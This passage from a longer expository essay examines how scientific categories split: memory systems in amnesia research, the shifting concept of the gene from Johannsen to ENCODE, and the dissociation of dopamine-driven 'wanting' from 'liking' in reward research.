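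For a time, researchers treated motor skills as a special case and assumed that amnesia affected all other kinds of memory. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire tested amnesic patients on reading mirror-reversed words, which takes practice but little skill with the hands. The patients got faster at the same rate as healthy people and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire proposed a division between declarative memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events, and procedural memory, skill that builds up gradually and that people can say little about.

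### Predicting the weather from cards

These were all single dissociations, so a critic could say that skills are easier to retain than facts. A patient who retained facts but not skills would be evidence against this explanation.

In one task, people forecast the weather from cards. On each trial they see one or more of four cards, guess rain or sunshine, and learn whether they were right. Each card predicts the weather only some of the time, so remembering a particular trial is of little use. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that amnesic patients improved from 50 per cent correct, which is chance, to about 65 per cent. Healthy people improved at the same rate.

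Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, gave the weather prediction task to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease who did not have dementia. Parkinson's disease damages the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The amnesic patients learned the predictions normally but remembered very little about the training session. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session normally but failed to learn the predictions. This could not have happened if both scores depended on one quantity.

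The result has held up less well as evidence about what the task measures. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older people were also impaired at predicting the weather, and that success seemed to depend on conscious processes such as testing hypotheses and keeping information in mind. If so, the patients with Parkinson's disease might have failed because they reasoned less well about the cards, rather than because they had lost a system for forming habits. But only the patients were impaired on Price's second task, which requires people to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. Her results therefore weaken the weather task as evidence for a habit system but support the existence of some such system.

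Researchers kept finding other things that amnesic patients could learn, and two categories were no longer enough. Squire's later classification, reprinted in Michaelian's *Is memory a natural kind?*, replaced "procedural" with the broader "nondeclarative".

| Kind of memory | Example | Main brain structures |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative: events | recalling last night's dinner | inner temporal lobe, diencephalon |
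| Declarative: facts | knowing a capital city | inner temporal lobe, diencephalon |
| Skills and habits | riding a bicycle | striatum |
| Priming and perceptual learning | recognising a word faster after seeing it recently | neocortex |
| Simple conditioning: emotional | fearing a sound that has come before a shock | amygdala |
| Simple conditioning: movements | blinking at a tone that has come before a puff of air | cerebellum |
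| Nonassociative learning | ceasing to startle at a repeated noise | reflex pathways |

Declarative memory is fairly unified, but Squire calls "nondeclarative" an umbrella term for several other systems. The term covers the kinds of memory that amnesia spares. Type 2 diabetes began as a category in much the same way, covering the cases left over after doctors had found a cause for type 1.

### How one memory store can produce two patterns

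The psychologists Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki argued in 1998 that a single memory system can explain some of these dissociations. They were replying to an experiment by Barbara Knowlton and Squire, in which people studied dot patterns that were distorted versions of a prototype they had not been shown. Amnesic patients were nearly as good as healthy people at judging whether new patterns belonged to the same category, but much worse at recognising the patterns they had studied. Knowlton and Squire had concluded that the brain learns categories separately from individual items.

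In Nosofsky and Zaki's model there is no separate knowledge of the category. People store the individual patterns they have seen and use them for both tasks. The similarity between a test pattern and a stored pattern is

$$s = e^{-cd}$$

where $d$ is how different the two patterns are and $c$ is sensitivity, meaning how finely the person's memory distinguishes similar things. Adding up a test pattern's similarity to every stored pattern shows how familiar it is. The model represents amnesia simply as a lower value of $c$.

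As a simplified example, suppose someone has stored ten patterns from one category, each at distance 1 from the other nine. A new member of the category is also at distance 1 from all ten, and a pattern from outside the category is at distance 3. The person sees two patterns and chooses each with probability proportional to its total similarity to the stored ones.

The recognition test pairs a studied pattern with a new member of the category. The studied pattern matches itself perfectly, so its total is $1 + 9e^{-c}$, while the new member's is $10e^{-c}$. The category test pairs a new member, whose total is again $10e^{-c}$, with an outsider, whose total is $10e^{-3c}$.

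| | Healthy memory ($c = 4$) | Amnesia ($c = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the studied pattern | 86% | 62% |
| Chooses the category member | over 99% | 98% |

Halving the sensitivity removes two-thirds of the person's advantage over guessing in the recognition test and hardly affects the category test. Recognition requires telling the studied pattern from very similar ones, while categorization needs only a rough resemblance. An experimenter who saw only these scores might conclude that amnesia had destroyed one system and spared another.

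The category test in this example is so easy that a ceiling on the scores hides much of the damage. People in the real experiment were far from perfect at judging categories, so Nosofsky and Zaki had to fit the model to the actual scores, and a change in sensitivity reproduced them well. This shows that the dot patterns did not establish two systems, though there may still be more than one.

A patient known as E.P. was harder to explain with the model. He judged categories normally but could not recognise a pattern even after seeing it forty times in a row. If his sensitivity was so low that he recognised nothing, the model predicts that he could not have judged categories either, since at $c = 0$ everything is equally similar to everything else.

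In 1999, Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery found a possible explanation for E.P.'s normal score. They told students that patterns had been flashed too briefly to notice during an earlier task, though none had been shown. The students then classified about 60 per cent of the test patterns correctly. The category members in the test resembled one another and the outsiders did not, so anyone paying attention could work out the category during the test. E.P. could have done this with his immediate memory, and his score may have had nothing to do with what he had studied.

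These criticisms are serious for experiments on categories, but they apply less easily to the rest of the evidence. H.M. kept the skill of mirror tracing for a year, which immediate memory can't explain. Lower sensitivity might explain how amnesic patients learned to predict the weather, since rough averages are enough to do well on that task, but patients with Parkinson's disease had the opposite pattern. A defender of a single store has to say that Parkinson's disease damages something else, such as the ability to learn from feedback. That may well be true, but it means that two things can fail separately, and the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the second one a memory system.

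### Dividing memory by what people do with it

Henry Roediger and others proposed another alternative, which distinguishes kinds of mental processing and doesn't need separate memory stores. On their view, people do well on a memory test when it requires the same processes they used to study the material.

In 1983 Larry Jacoby had people either read a word such as "cold" on its own or produce it themselves as the opposite of "hot". Those who had produced the word were more likely to recognise it later as one they had studied, but those who had read it were more likely to identify it when it flashed up briefly. This is a double dissociation in people with no brain damage. Roediger argued that producing an opposite requires thinking about meaning, which helps recognition, whereas reading gives practice with the word's appearance, which helps in identifying it at a glance.

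On the systems view, the important difference between memory tests is whether they require conscious recollection. In 1989 Teresa Blaxton separated this from whether they rely on the meaning or the appearance of words. In one of her tests, people tried to recall studied words from cues that merely looked like them, so the test required conscious recollection but relied on appearance. The results resembled those of other tests that relied on appearance, as Roediger's view predicts.

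Amnesic patients are a problem for this view. If the distinction between meaning and appearance explained amnesia, H.M. should have failed any test that relied on meaning. But soon after seeing some members of a category, he was more likely to name them as examples of it, as healthy people are, even though he could not recall seeing them. His amnesia impaired conscious recollection but spared other forms of memory.

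Processing does help to explain differences among the spared abilities. H.M. read words that had entered dictionaries after 1965, long after his operation. Seeing them made him better at identifying them when they flashed up again, but no more likely to use them when asked to complete a word from its first three letters. With older words he did normally on both tests. The completion test probably depends on already having the word in one's vocabulary. "Priming", a single entry in Squire's table, therefore covers at least two things.

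### Dinner and Canberra

Endel Tulving divided declarative memory into episodic memory, for events in one's own past, and semantic memory, for general knowledge. He later placed more emphasis on autonoetic consciousness, his term for the awareness of having been present at a remembered event. Someone who recalls being taught that Canberra is Australia's capital has an episodic memory of the lesson, but most people who know the fact cannot recall learning it.

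The patient K.C. seems to have lost one kind of memory and kept most of another. *Memory as Social Glue* describes how a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and damaged much else in his brain. He could no longer re-experience events from any part of his life, but he retained most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. The difference can't be due to the age of the memories, since both the events and the facts were old.

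Practice could still explain why someone forgets events but remembers facts. People hear and use the name of their old school hundreds of times, whereas any particular day there happened only once, so a general weakening of memory would affect the event first. Semantic dementia counts against this explanation because it shows the reverse pattern. Patients lose the meanings of words and the uses of common objects but often remember recent events in their own lives fairly well.

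H.M.'s case is less clear. Researchers who tested him in the decades after his operation reported well-formed memories of his youth. By the age of 76 he could not describe a single event from a specific time and place, though he still knew facts about his childhood. Some concluded that episodic memories always need the inner temporal lobe, however old they are. Squire objects that new scans had shown other damage to H.M.'s brain by then, and that H.M. might have had these memories at first but lost them because he could not refresh them. He also cites other patients with severe amnesia whose memories of early life were intact.

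Andonovski argues in *Autonoesis and the Galilean science of memory* that even a perfect patient would not isolate episodic memory, because real tasks nearly always involve several systems. A researcher who studies one system in isolation is idealising, like a physicist who ignores friction. Andonovski also says that the episodic system is neither necessary nor sufficient for tasks that people call episodic. H.M., for example, could pick out magazine photographs he had seen six months earlier as well as healthy people could, though he had studied each one for twenty seconds and they had studied each for only one second. He probably chose the pictures that felt familiar, without recalling that he had seen them.

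### Is memory a natural kind?

Even if the brain has several memory systems, memory could still be one kind of thing, because the systems might have enough in common, as dogs and dingoes do. Michaelian accepts this but argues that memory is not a natural kind.

He borrows a test from David Marr's work on vision. Two systems belong to one kind only if a natural description fits both at three levels: the information-processing task they perform, the procedure they use and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Episodic and semantic memory pass this test because both make information from the past available again, they use similar procedures and brain structures, and amnesia affects them in similar ways. By the same test, the memory of a present-day computer is not the same kind as human memory, since facts about one rarely help predict how the other goes wrong.

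Declarative and nondeclarative memory fail, Michaelian argues, because most nondeclarative memory doesn't process stored information at all. When someone learns to blink at a tone, the neurons in the reflex pathway change, and that change fully explains the blink. Saying that the pathway also stores the information that a puff of air is coming adds nothing. Declarative memory is different. If I remember that every day this week was warm, I may infer that today will be warm and leave my sweater at home. Nobody can explain that without mentioning what I remembered. (Michaelian makes an exception for priming, which he thinks does process information.)

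Michaelian concludes that "memory" may be like "jade", and that psychologists should not look for a general theory of it. He considers the objection that all learning changes the connections between neurons, and replies that this is only one of the three levels and that the brain has few other ways to change. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has similarly compared memory and morality.

In *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, Najenson argues that the existence of different memory systems does not imply different kinds of memory. He claims that nondeclarative memory, like declarative memory, must be described in terms of stored information. He also argues that motor memory can be flexible, although Michaelian and those who share his view usually attribute flexibility only to declarative memory.

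The experiments give Najenson some support. Patients who learned to trace one pattern in a mirror could trace another, so they had learned more than a fixed series of movements. It is also hard to say what the amnesic patients learned from the weather cards without mentioning which cards predicted rain. Michaelian could reply that a full description of their neurons would explain every guess. But that kind of description would presumably also explain why someone left a sweater at home, so this reply could undermine his own distinction. His argument is stronger for simple reflexes than for skills and habits.

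Najenson also shows only that the usual criteria do not rule out a general kind, which leaves open whether there is one. If all memory systems store information, the kind may be so broad that membership in it supports few predictions. For example, someone who learns that H.M. has lost "memory" can't tell from that whether he can still ride a bicycle.

### Where episodic memory ends

Declarative memory might still contain a natural kind. Sen Cheng and Markus Werning argued in 2016 that episodic memory is one. They used Richard Boyd's view that a natural kind is a class of things that share a cluster of properties because of an underlying mechanism. The members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed.

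Andonovski (2018), in *Is Episodic Memory a Natural Kind?*, sets out their proposal. An episode is a series of events in order, such as Elena leaving the house, meeting a friend, taking a cab and entering a club. To have an episodic memory of it, a person must represent the events in sequence and be able to replay them mentally in that order. The episode must have happened, the person must have experienced it reliably, and a memory trace must connect the experience to the present representation.

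Cheng and Werning trace these properties to the hippocampus. Its neurons fire in sequence as events unfold. A process called theta phase precession compresses several seconds of events into an interval short enough for the connections between neurons to strengthen. Later, when the person rests, the neurons fire in the same order again. Cheng and Werning think this one mechanism explains why the properties occur together.

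Andonovski grants for the sake of argument that the mechanism exists. He first objects that it should settle disputes between rival classifications of memories, as interbreeding rules out many proposed classifications of animals, but Cheng and Werning do not use it that way. They derive their conditions from an analysis of the concept of episodic memory and only then look for a matching mechanism. He also objects that treating every condition as necessary brings back the idea that kinds have essences, which Boyd's view rejects.

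Cheng and Werning's definition requires that the episode really happened, which illustrates the first objection. Someone may vividly remember a party that never took place. By this definition that is not an episodic memory, but the account of firing sequences doesn't imply that the hippocampus must work differently. The boundary seems to come from what people ordinarily mean by "remember". *Memory and the Search for Natural Kinds*, a chapter that defends the natural-kind view, relies on hippocampal replay and "scenario construction", the building of a scene in the mind.

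People build mental scenes of the future as well as the past. K.C. could not imagine personal events any better than he could re-experience them, and in several theories proposed this century, one system supports both remembering and imagining. If these theories are right, the category that replaces episodic memory will include picturing next week's dinner, which people don't call memory, as well as recalling last night's.

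## The gene

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, and everyone else learned it from geneticists. The category has still split at least twice, so this can happen to terms scientists coin as well as to those they inherit from ordinary speech.

Johannsen shortened "pangene", a term from Hugo de Vries's theory of heredity, to "gene" because he wanted a word that didn't imply any theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he meant only that "something" in the egg and sperm can help determine a property of the organism. Geneticists soon added a lot to that meaning.

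### One unit with four jobs

Early geneticists inferred genes from breeding experiments. Suppose a tall line of peas crossed with a short line gives only tall plants, and those plants crossed with each other give about three tall plants for every short one. A single gene with two versions, called alleles, explains both results.

Many traits do not follow Mendel's pattern so neatly. In William Castle's experiments with hooded rats, alleles seemed to be altered by the alleles they had shared a cell with. In *Gene*, Griffiths and Stotz (2008) describe the circular argument that followed. Geneticists could recognise a single gene only by its effect on a single trait, but they could not say what counted as a single trait without assuming that one gene controlled it. They ended the dispute by defining traits that followed Mendel's pattern as having one gene and all other traits as having several.

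From about 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students, working with fruit flies, mapped genes in a line along the chromosomes. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the two members of a pair can swap matching segments before they go into separate eggs or sperm. This swapping, called recombination, separates two genes more often the farther apart they are. Morgan's group therefore worked out the order of the genes by counting how often flies inherited only one of two traits that were usually inherited together.

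Geneticists now treated the gene as a single unit in four respects. Parents passed it on as a unit, recombination moved it whole, mutation changed it as a whole, and it was the unit that affected the organism. Petter Portin explains in *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene* why mutation seemed to fit this view. Hermann Muller had found that the number of mutations rises in proportion to the dose of X-rays. Radiation comes in separate packets, so geneticists supposed that the genetic material came in separate units too.

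Nobody had shown that one unit did all four jobs. Recombination inside a gene is so rare that fly breeders had little chance of noticing it. Someone who examines 5,000 flies will probably miss an event that happens once in 100,000. Most of Morgan's school also did not need to know what genes were made of. Morgan said on accepting his Nobel Prize that for breeding experiments "it does not make the slightest difference" whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

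Geneticists had found that moving a gene to another place on the chromosome could change its effect. They called this a position effect and distinguished it from a mutation, which altered the gene itself. Richard Goldschmidt argued that both were changes to the same chromosome that differed in size, and he denied that separate genes existed. Most of his colleagues found this unacceptable, partly because it would have meant abandoning research that was going well.

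### Benzer's viruses

Between 1954 and 1961 Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had moved into biology, mapped one small region of the virus T4 in enough detail to test whether the four jobs belonged together. T4 is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and its host is *E. coli*.

Benzer used mutants of the phage T4 with damage in a region called rII. These mutants multiply in one strain of the bacterium, B, but not in another, K. He infected B with two different mutants at once and then spread their offspring on K. An offspring could grow there only if recombination had given it the undamaged part of each parent's rII region. Each one that grew left a clear spot in the layer of bacteria, so Benzer could find one normal phage among millions. LibreTexts' *Fundamental Properties of Genes* explains that phages suit such work because an infected cell releases so many of them.

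He also tested whether two mutations were in the same gene by infecting K with both mutants together. If growth in K requires two products and each mutant fails to make a different one, each supplies what the other lacks, and the phages multiply. If both fail to make the same product, neither can help the other. For comparison, he needed the case in which one chromosome carries both mutations and the other none. The undamaged chromosome then supplies everything, wherever the mutations lie. Geneticists call two mutations on the same chromosome *cis* and two on different chromosomes *trans*, so this is called the cis-trans test.

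According to Harvard's *Benzer Phage System*, the mutations fell into two neighbouring groups, which Benzer called A and B, and mutations in the same group failed to help one another. By the test of function, rII therefore contained two genes. But two mutations within A could still recombine to give a normal phage, so recombination could occur within a gene.

Benzer proposed three new words:

- the **cistron** is the unit of function, as the cis-trans test defines it
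- the **muton** is the smallest piece that can change and produce a mutant
- the **recon** is the smallest piece that recombination can exchange but not divide

A cistron contains many mutons and recons. Biologists now know that mutation can change a single pair of bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and that recombination can separate neighbouring pairs. In *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, Benzer (1959) tested whether these pieces lie in a single line by comparing mutants that had lost overlapping stretches of the region. The pattern of overlaps fitted a line without branches.

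Field's idea of partial reference fits the word "gene" well as geneticists used it before Benzer. They accepted three sentences that no single reading of the word makes true together. "Mutation can change a gene" is true whether "gene" means cistron, muton or recon. But "recombination never divides a gene" is true of recons and false of cistrons, while "a whole gene is needed to make a product" is true of cistrons and false of recons.

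Biologists almost immediately identified the cistron with the gene, though Griffiths and Stotz note that people could have taken Benzer's result as a victory for Goldschmidt. The words "muton" and "recon" disappeared because "base pair" served for both. "Gene" was kept for one of the concepts that replaced the original, much as "fish" was kept for the animals that remained after zoologists removed the whales.

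### One stretch of DNA, one product

The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, made this choice look natural. In 1958 Crick proposed that the order of bases in DNA is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and reads the RNA in groups of three bases, called codons, each of which specifies an amino acid. A gene could therefore be a continuous run of bases that specifies one protein chain. Philosophers call this the classical molecular gene.

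The new definition excluded some things that had counted as genes before. Certain stretches of DNA control when a distant gene is active. Breeders can follow the inheritance of a variant in such a stretch as they follow any other Mendelian factor, so the stretch was a gene by the older test. But cells make no product from it, so it is not a molecular gene.

Some genes produce RNA that does its own work in the cell and is never translated into protein. Biologists easily accommodated these by changing "protein" to "product" in the definition of a gene, but other discoveries were harder to fit.

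In the late 1970s, biologists found that the coding parts of a gene in an animal or plant are often separated by other DNA. The cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, then splices the RNA by cutting out the intervening parts (introns) and joining the remaining ones (exons). The cell can splice the same RNA in different ways, so one gene can have several products. For example, if a gene has four exons and the cell can keep or drop each of the middle two, it can make four different messenger RNAs.

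Genes can also overlap, and the cell can read the DNA they share from a different starting point for each. The bases ATGGCATTC, read from the first letter, give the codons ATG, GCA and TTC, which specify methionine, alanine and phenylalanine. Starting one letter later gives TGG and CAT, which specify tryptophan and histidine. Both readings can encode part of a protein because every triplet of bases specifies an amino acid, except for three "stop" codons, which end the protein.

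Griffiths and Stotz give the example of *nad1*, a gene that in wheat is broken into separate stretches of DNA. It specifies a protein of 325 amino acids, which takes fewer than a thousand bases, but these bases are in five pieces scattered over at least 40,000 bases, among unrelated coding sequences. The cell copies the pieces into four separate RNAs and joins them. The DNA also lacks the codon at which reading begins, which the cell creates by changing one base of the RNA. One of the introns contains the code for another protein. In mammals the code for the corresponding protein is a single uninterrupted stretch.

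The ENCODE project began in 2003 with the aim of identifying every functional element in human DNA. Its results suggested that departures from the classical molecular gene, which biologists had been able to treat as oddities, were common. Its researchers found many overlapping products and learned that cells copy most of the genome into RNA. Being copied into RNA was therefore not enough to make a stretch of DNA a gene, and biologists had to decide which RNAs have a function. In 2007 members of the project defined a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products".

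### How many genes is CDKN2A?

The definitions can diverge widely for human DNA such as CDKN2A, a region of chromosome 9 that helps prevent cancer. Cells make two main proteins from it, p16 and p14ARF ("ARF" stands for "alternative reading frame"). The coding sequence for each protein starts in its own exon, 1α for p16 and 1β for p14ARF, and continues into exon 2. The cell reads exon 2 in a different frame for each protein, as with the nine bases above. The p16 coding sequence ends a few codons into exon 3, while the p14ARF sequence ends within exon 2.

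The two proteins therefore share DNA but have no stretch of amino acids in common, and they have different functions. p16 blocks enzymes that push a cell towards dividing. p14ARF protects another protein, p53, which can stop a damaged cell from dividing or kill it.

CDKN2A is usually one gene when genes are counted by inheritance, because its parts lie so close together that parents nearly always pass them on as a unit. In some families, a damaged copy raises the risk of melanoma, a skin cancer. CDKN2A is two genes under the classical molecular definition, which has one gene for each protein chain, though the two share an exon. It is also one gene in the standard databases, where it has one entry under one name.

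Benzer's test does not settle the question. Suppose one chromosome has a fault in exon 1α and its partner has a fault in exon 1β. The cell can still make p14ARF from the first chromosome and p16 from the second, so the faults are in different cistrons. But a fault in exon 2 can ruin both proteins, and a chromosome with such a fault cannot make up for either of the other faults. The test therefore puts the exon 2 fault in the same cistron as each of the other two, even though it puts those two in different cistrons.

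ENCODE's definition depends on what "overlapping" means. The two products overlap in the DNA that specifies them, which suggests one gene, but the proteins share no amino acid sequence, which suggests two. This ambiguity doesn't hinder cancer researchers, because they can say which exon is damaged and which protein is missing.

### Dividing the word

The philosopher Lenny Moss separates two ideas that the word "gene" combines. A Gene-P is any difference in DNA that predicts a difference in the organism's phenotype (the "P"), meaning its observable traits. A Gene-D is a stretch of DNA that serves as a resource in development because cells use it as a template for some product.

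Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus. As a Gene-P, "the gene for cystic fibrosis" is any of the many faults that lead to the disease when a child inherits one from each parent. These faults are united by something that has stopped working, not by a common sequence. The Gene-D is the stretch of DNA they damage. It specifies a channel that carries chloride through cell membranes in the lungs, pancreas, sweat glands and elsewhere, and contains no instructions for cystic fibrosis.

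A Gene-P predicts a trait, while a Gene-D contains a template for a protein or an RNA. The effect of that molecule on the body depends on many other genes and on the environment. Moss thinks people go wrong when they combine the two concepts and conclude that some gene contains a template for a trait.

Griffiths and Stotz distinguish three concepts of the gene in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*. The instrumental gene is close to Moss's Gene-P and to the classical gene. Breeders and population geneticists use it to follow inheritance, usually without needing to know what the DNA looks like. The nominal gene, a term they take from Richard Burian, is a sequence that biologists have labelled a gene in a database. The postgenomic gene is the collection of DNA elements that a cell uses to make a particular product, even if those elements are scattered.

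| | What picks it out | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gene | a pattern of inheritance | breeding, medical pedigrees, population genetics |
| Nominal gene | an accepted label on a sequence | databases, comparing genomes |
| Postgenomic gene | the product a cell makes | explaining how DNA contributes to a molecule |

The nominal gene is the least principled of these. Thomas Fogle argues that biologists call a sequence a gene when it resembles other genes closely enough. It may have start and stop codons, a nearby region that switches it on, and products that are not too different from one another. Biologists have no theory for weighing these features and weigh them differently from case to case. Wheat's *nad1* counts as a gene because of what it makes, even though it is split into pieces. Fogle thinks this practice hides important differences. Burian replies that a shared list of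 named sequences is valuable in itself.

Tudor Baetu defends sequence-based genes more strongly in *Syntax based gene concepts* (2010). He says Griffiths and Stotz predict that postgenomic concepts will soon replace the nominal gene. He finds this prediction strange, because laboratories everywhere use software daily to find likely genes from patterns in the sequence. The signals that direct splicing are also in the sequence, so a sequence can be a gene and still have many products. Baetu is right about the practice, and the nominal gene shows no sign of disappearing. But Griffiths and Stotz write in their 2008 chapter that none of the three concepts can be neglected, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

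Kenneth Waters thinks molecular biologists have one concept of the gene and don't need several. On his view, a gene is always a gene *for* the sequence of some product at some stage of its production, and it consists of the bases that determine that sequence. The gene for a newly copied RNA includes the introns, because the RNA does, but the gene for the finished protein does not. The question of how many genes CDKN2A contains is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a product. There is one gene for p16 and another for p14ARF, and exon 2 belongs to both.

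Waters's account describes well how molecular biologists talk, and it explains why introns did not halt research. It fits edited RNA less well, such as the start codon in wheat, where a base in the product does not correspond to the one in the DNA. It also leaves out the instrumental gene, since a variant in a control region can follow Mendel's pattern without determining the sequence of any product. Waters may have found what unifies the uses of "gene" within molecular biology, but breeders still use the word for something different.

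### Asking the biologists

Most of these arguments rest on philosophers' reading of scientific papers. In a study published in 2004, Stotz, Griffiths and the biologist Rob Knight surveyed biologists at the University of Sydney to find out whether those in different fields think of genes differently. The answers suggested differences between fields, but the team claimed only tentative support for some of its hypotheses.

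That caution was appropriate, because the biologists all worked at one university and questionnaire answers may not match how people use a word in the lab. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy later stated more firmly that the survey showed different subfields prefer different gene concepts. Stotz and Griffiths (2004), in *Genes*, describe the completed survey and a second one that was still under way. They say their aim was to map the variation in the concept and its causes, not to find a correct definition. The survey therefore gives modest evidence that the variation exists outside philosophy, but no evidence about which concept biologists should use.

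### Why the word still works

Laboratory biologists rarely have to decide what a gene is, because they can nearly always use a more exact term. Biologists writing about CDKN2A, for example, can name the exon, the transcript and the protein. Griffiths and Stotz make a similar point about the search for "the gene for" a molecule. Once researchers find the DNA that a cell uses to make the molecule, they can detect, copy or switch off that DNA, whether or not its pieces count as one gene.

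Biologists also benefit from using the different concepts together. Marcel Weber studied how biologists identified the genes that organise the fruit fly embryo. They crossed mutant flies to find roughly where on the chromosome the difference lay, then isolated the DNA there and investigated its products. The search started with an instrumental gene and ended with a molecular one, and having one word for both made it easy for breeders to pass results to chemists. Biologists have mostly ignored proposed replacements for the word "gene".

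The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* distinguishes the working theory of how cells copy, use and regulate genes from the claim that genes direct all the processes of life. Researchers rely on the working theory in their everyday experiments and can do without the larger claim, which has no rigorous formulation.

The word "gene" causes more difficulty when an answer depends entirely on it, as with "How many genes do humans have?" Under Taylor and Vickers's rules, the case for dropping the word would be strongest here. The Human Genome Project arrived at about 23,000, but it counted only genes for proteins, which it recognised by their open reading frames (runs of codons from a start to a stop). Counting genes for functional RNA as well gives a much larger number, and how much larger depends on what counts as functional.

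Even the number of genes for proteins depends on a choice about short reading frames. Three of the 64 codons are stops, so in random DNA the chance that *n* codons in a row contain no stop is

$$\left(\frac{61}{64}\right)^n$$

A random stretch of DNA has about a 24 per cent chance of running for 30 codons without a stop codon, and less than a 1 per cent chance of running for 100. Short open reading frames are therefore common by chance, so the people who label genes in databases traditionally ignored most frames of under 100 codons.

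Researchers can now check which frames cells read. In a method called ribosome profiling, they stop the ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, and sequence the pieces of RNA inside them. They have found ribosomes on thousands of short frames that annotators had not listed, including some in RNA thought to specify no protein.

A ribosome's presence does not show that the resulting protein does anything. The cell may break the protein down at once, or reading the frame may matter because it slows production of another protein from the same RNA. GENCODE, one of the main catalogues of human genes, therefore lists many of these frames separately, without counting each as a new protein-coding gene. Researchers can look up a short frame and test what it does before anyone decides whether to call it a gene.

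## Wellbeing, pleasure and pain

Wellbeing is how well things are going for a person, which differs from how good the person is or how much other people benefit. Philosophers call what is good for a person in this sense prudential value. *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* (Gavran Miloš, 2026) gives the example of someone who has money for a long-desired trip and then learns that a person close to them needs it to treat a rare illness. Giving the money away is morally good, but the giver loses something that was in their own interest.

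In everyday life, people judge someone's wellbeing by what she enjoys, what she pursues, what hurts her and how she describes her life. This works because these signs usually agree. For example, a man who orders the same dish every week presumably likes it. But experimenters have found conditions in which such inferences fail.

### Rats that enjoy sugar but will not eat

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too until experiments on rats changed their minds.

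Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on an animal's effort. Food intake was unsuitable because, as the review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, an animal has to approach food and choose to swallow it, which takes motivation as well as pleasure. He therefore put liquids straight into rats' mouths and watched their faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same.

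He and his colleagues then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when a sweet solution reached their mouths, they reacted as happily as normal rats.

Two further results make it less likely that lip-licking is a mere reflex, like a knee jerk. After the researchers trained the rats to dislike the sweet taste, the rats gaped and shook their heads in response to it. A drug that does not work through dopamine also increased their positive reactions to a different sweet taste, although the rats still would not feed themselves.

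Stimulating rats' dopamine systems makes them pursue and eat more food, but their faces show no more pleasure in it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment in which rats had learned to associate a sound with a reward. The researchers injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain. The rats then worked much harder for the reward whenever the sound played. Their effort fell back within a minute or so after the sound stopped, though their dopamine stayed high for an hour.

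Berridge and Robinson call this dopamine-driven pull "wanting", or incentive salience, and they call the pleasure reaction "liking". "Liking" depends on a few "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Injecting opioids or some other chemicals into a hotspot can double or triple the signs of "liking", but injecting dopamine does not. Injecting the same opioid just outside the hotspot can make a rat eat more without enjoying the food more.

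So each process can change without the other, and researchers used the same kind of evidence to divide memory into several kinds. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, also argued that dopamine does not enable animals to learn about rewards. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, list learning as a third component alongside "liking" and "wanting".

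An experiment with very salty water shows why learning is separate. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a mouthful of water three times as salty as the ocean, and they shrank from the lever. Then the researchers used drugs to make the rats short of salt overnight, a state they had never been in. The next day, before tasting the water again, the rats jumped on the lever and nibbled it. They had learned nothing new about the lever, and they had never enjoyed the water it predicted.

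Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation only "apparent". In his theory, a gene that makes something a goal has to produce both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it, and a single specification of the goal can produce both. The two processes may have evolved this way, but they could still fail separately.

A more serious doubt concerns what the rats feel. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that science cannot determine whether animals have any. Berridge thinks animals share many emotional processes with people, but he also believes "liking" can occur without a feeling of pleasure. Evidence from rats alone therefore cannot show that felt pleasure and felt desire can occur separately.

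People's own reports support the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and some patients become apathetic towards food and other rewards, but they still rate sugar, chocolate and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it.

### Craving without enjoyment

Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is largely excessive "wanting". Repeated, intermittent use of a drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system overreact to the drug, and to anything associated with it, for months or years. The person's "wanting" grows even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before, or less.

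The older explanation was that people keep taking drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. But people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine, which is highly addictive, causes fairly mild withdrawal. One study followed cocaine users through 28 days without the drug and found no lasting mood disturbance. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, and that withdrawal can itself strengthen "wanting". They do not claim to explain all drug use. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

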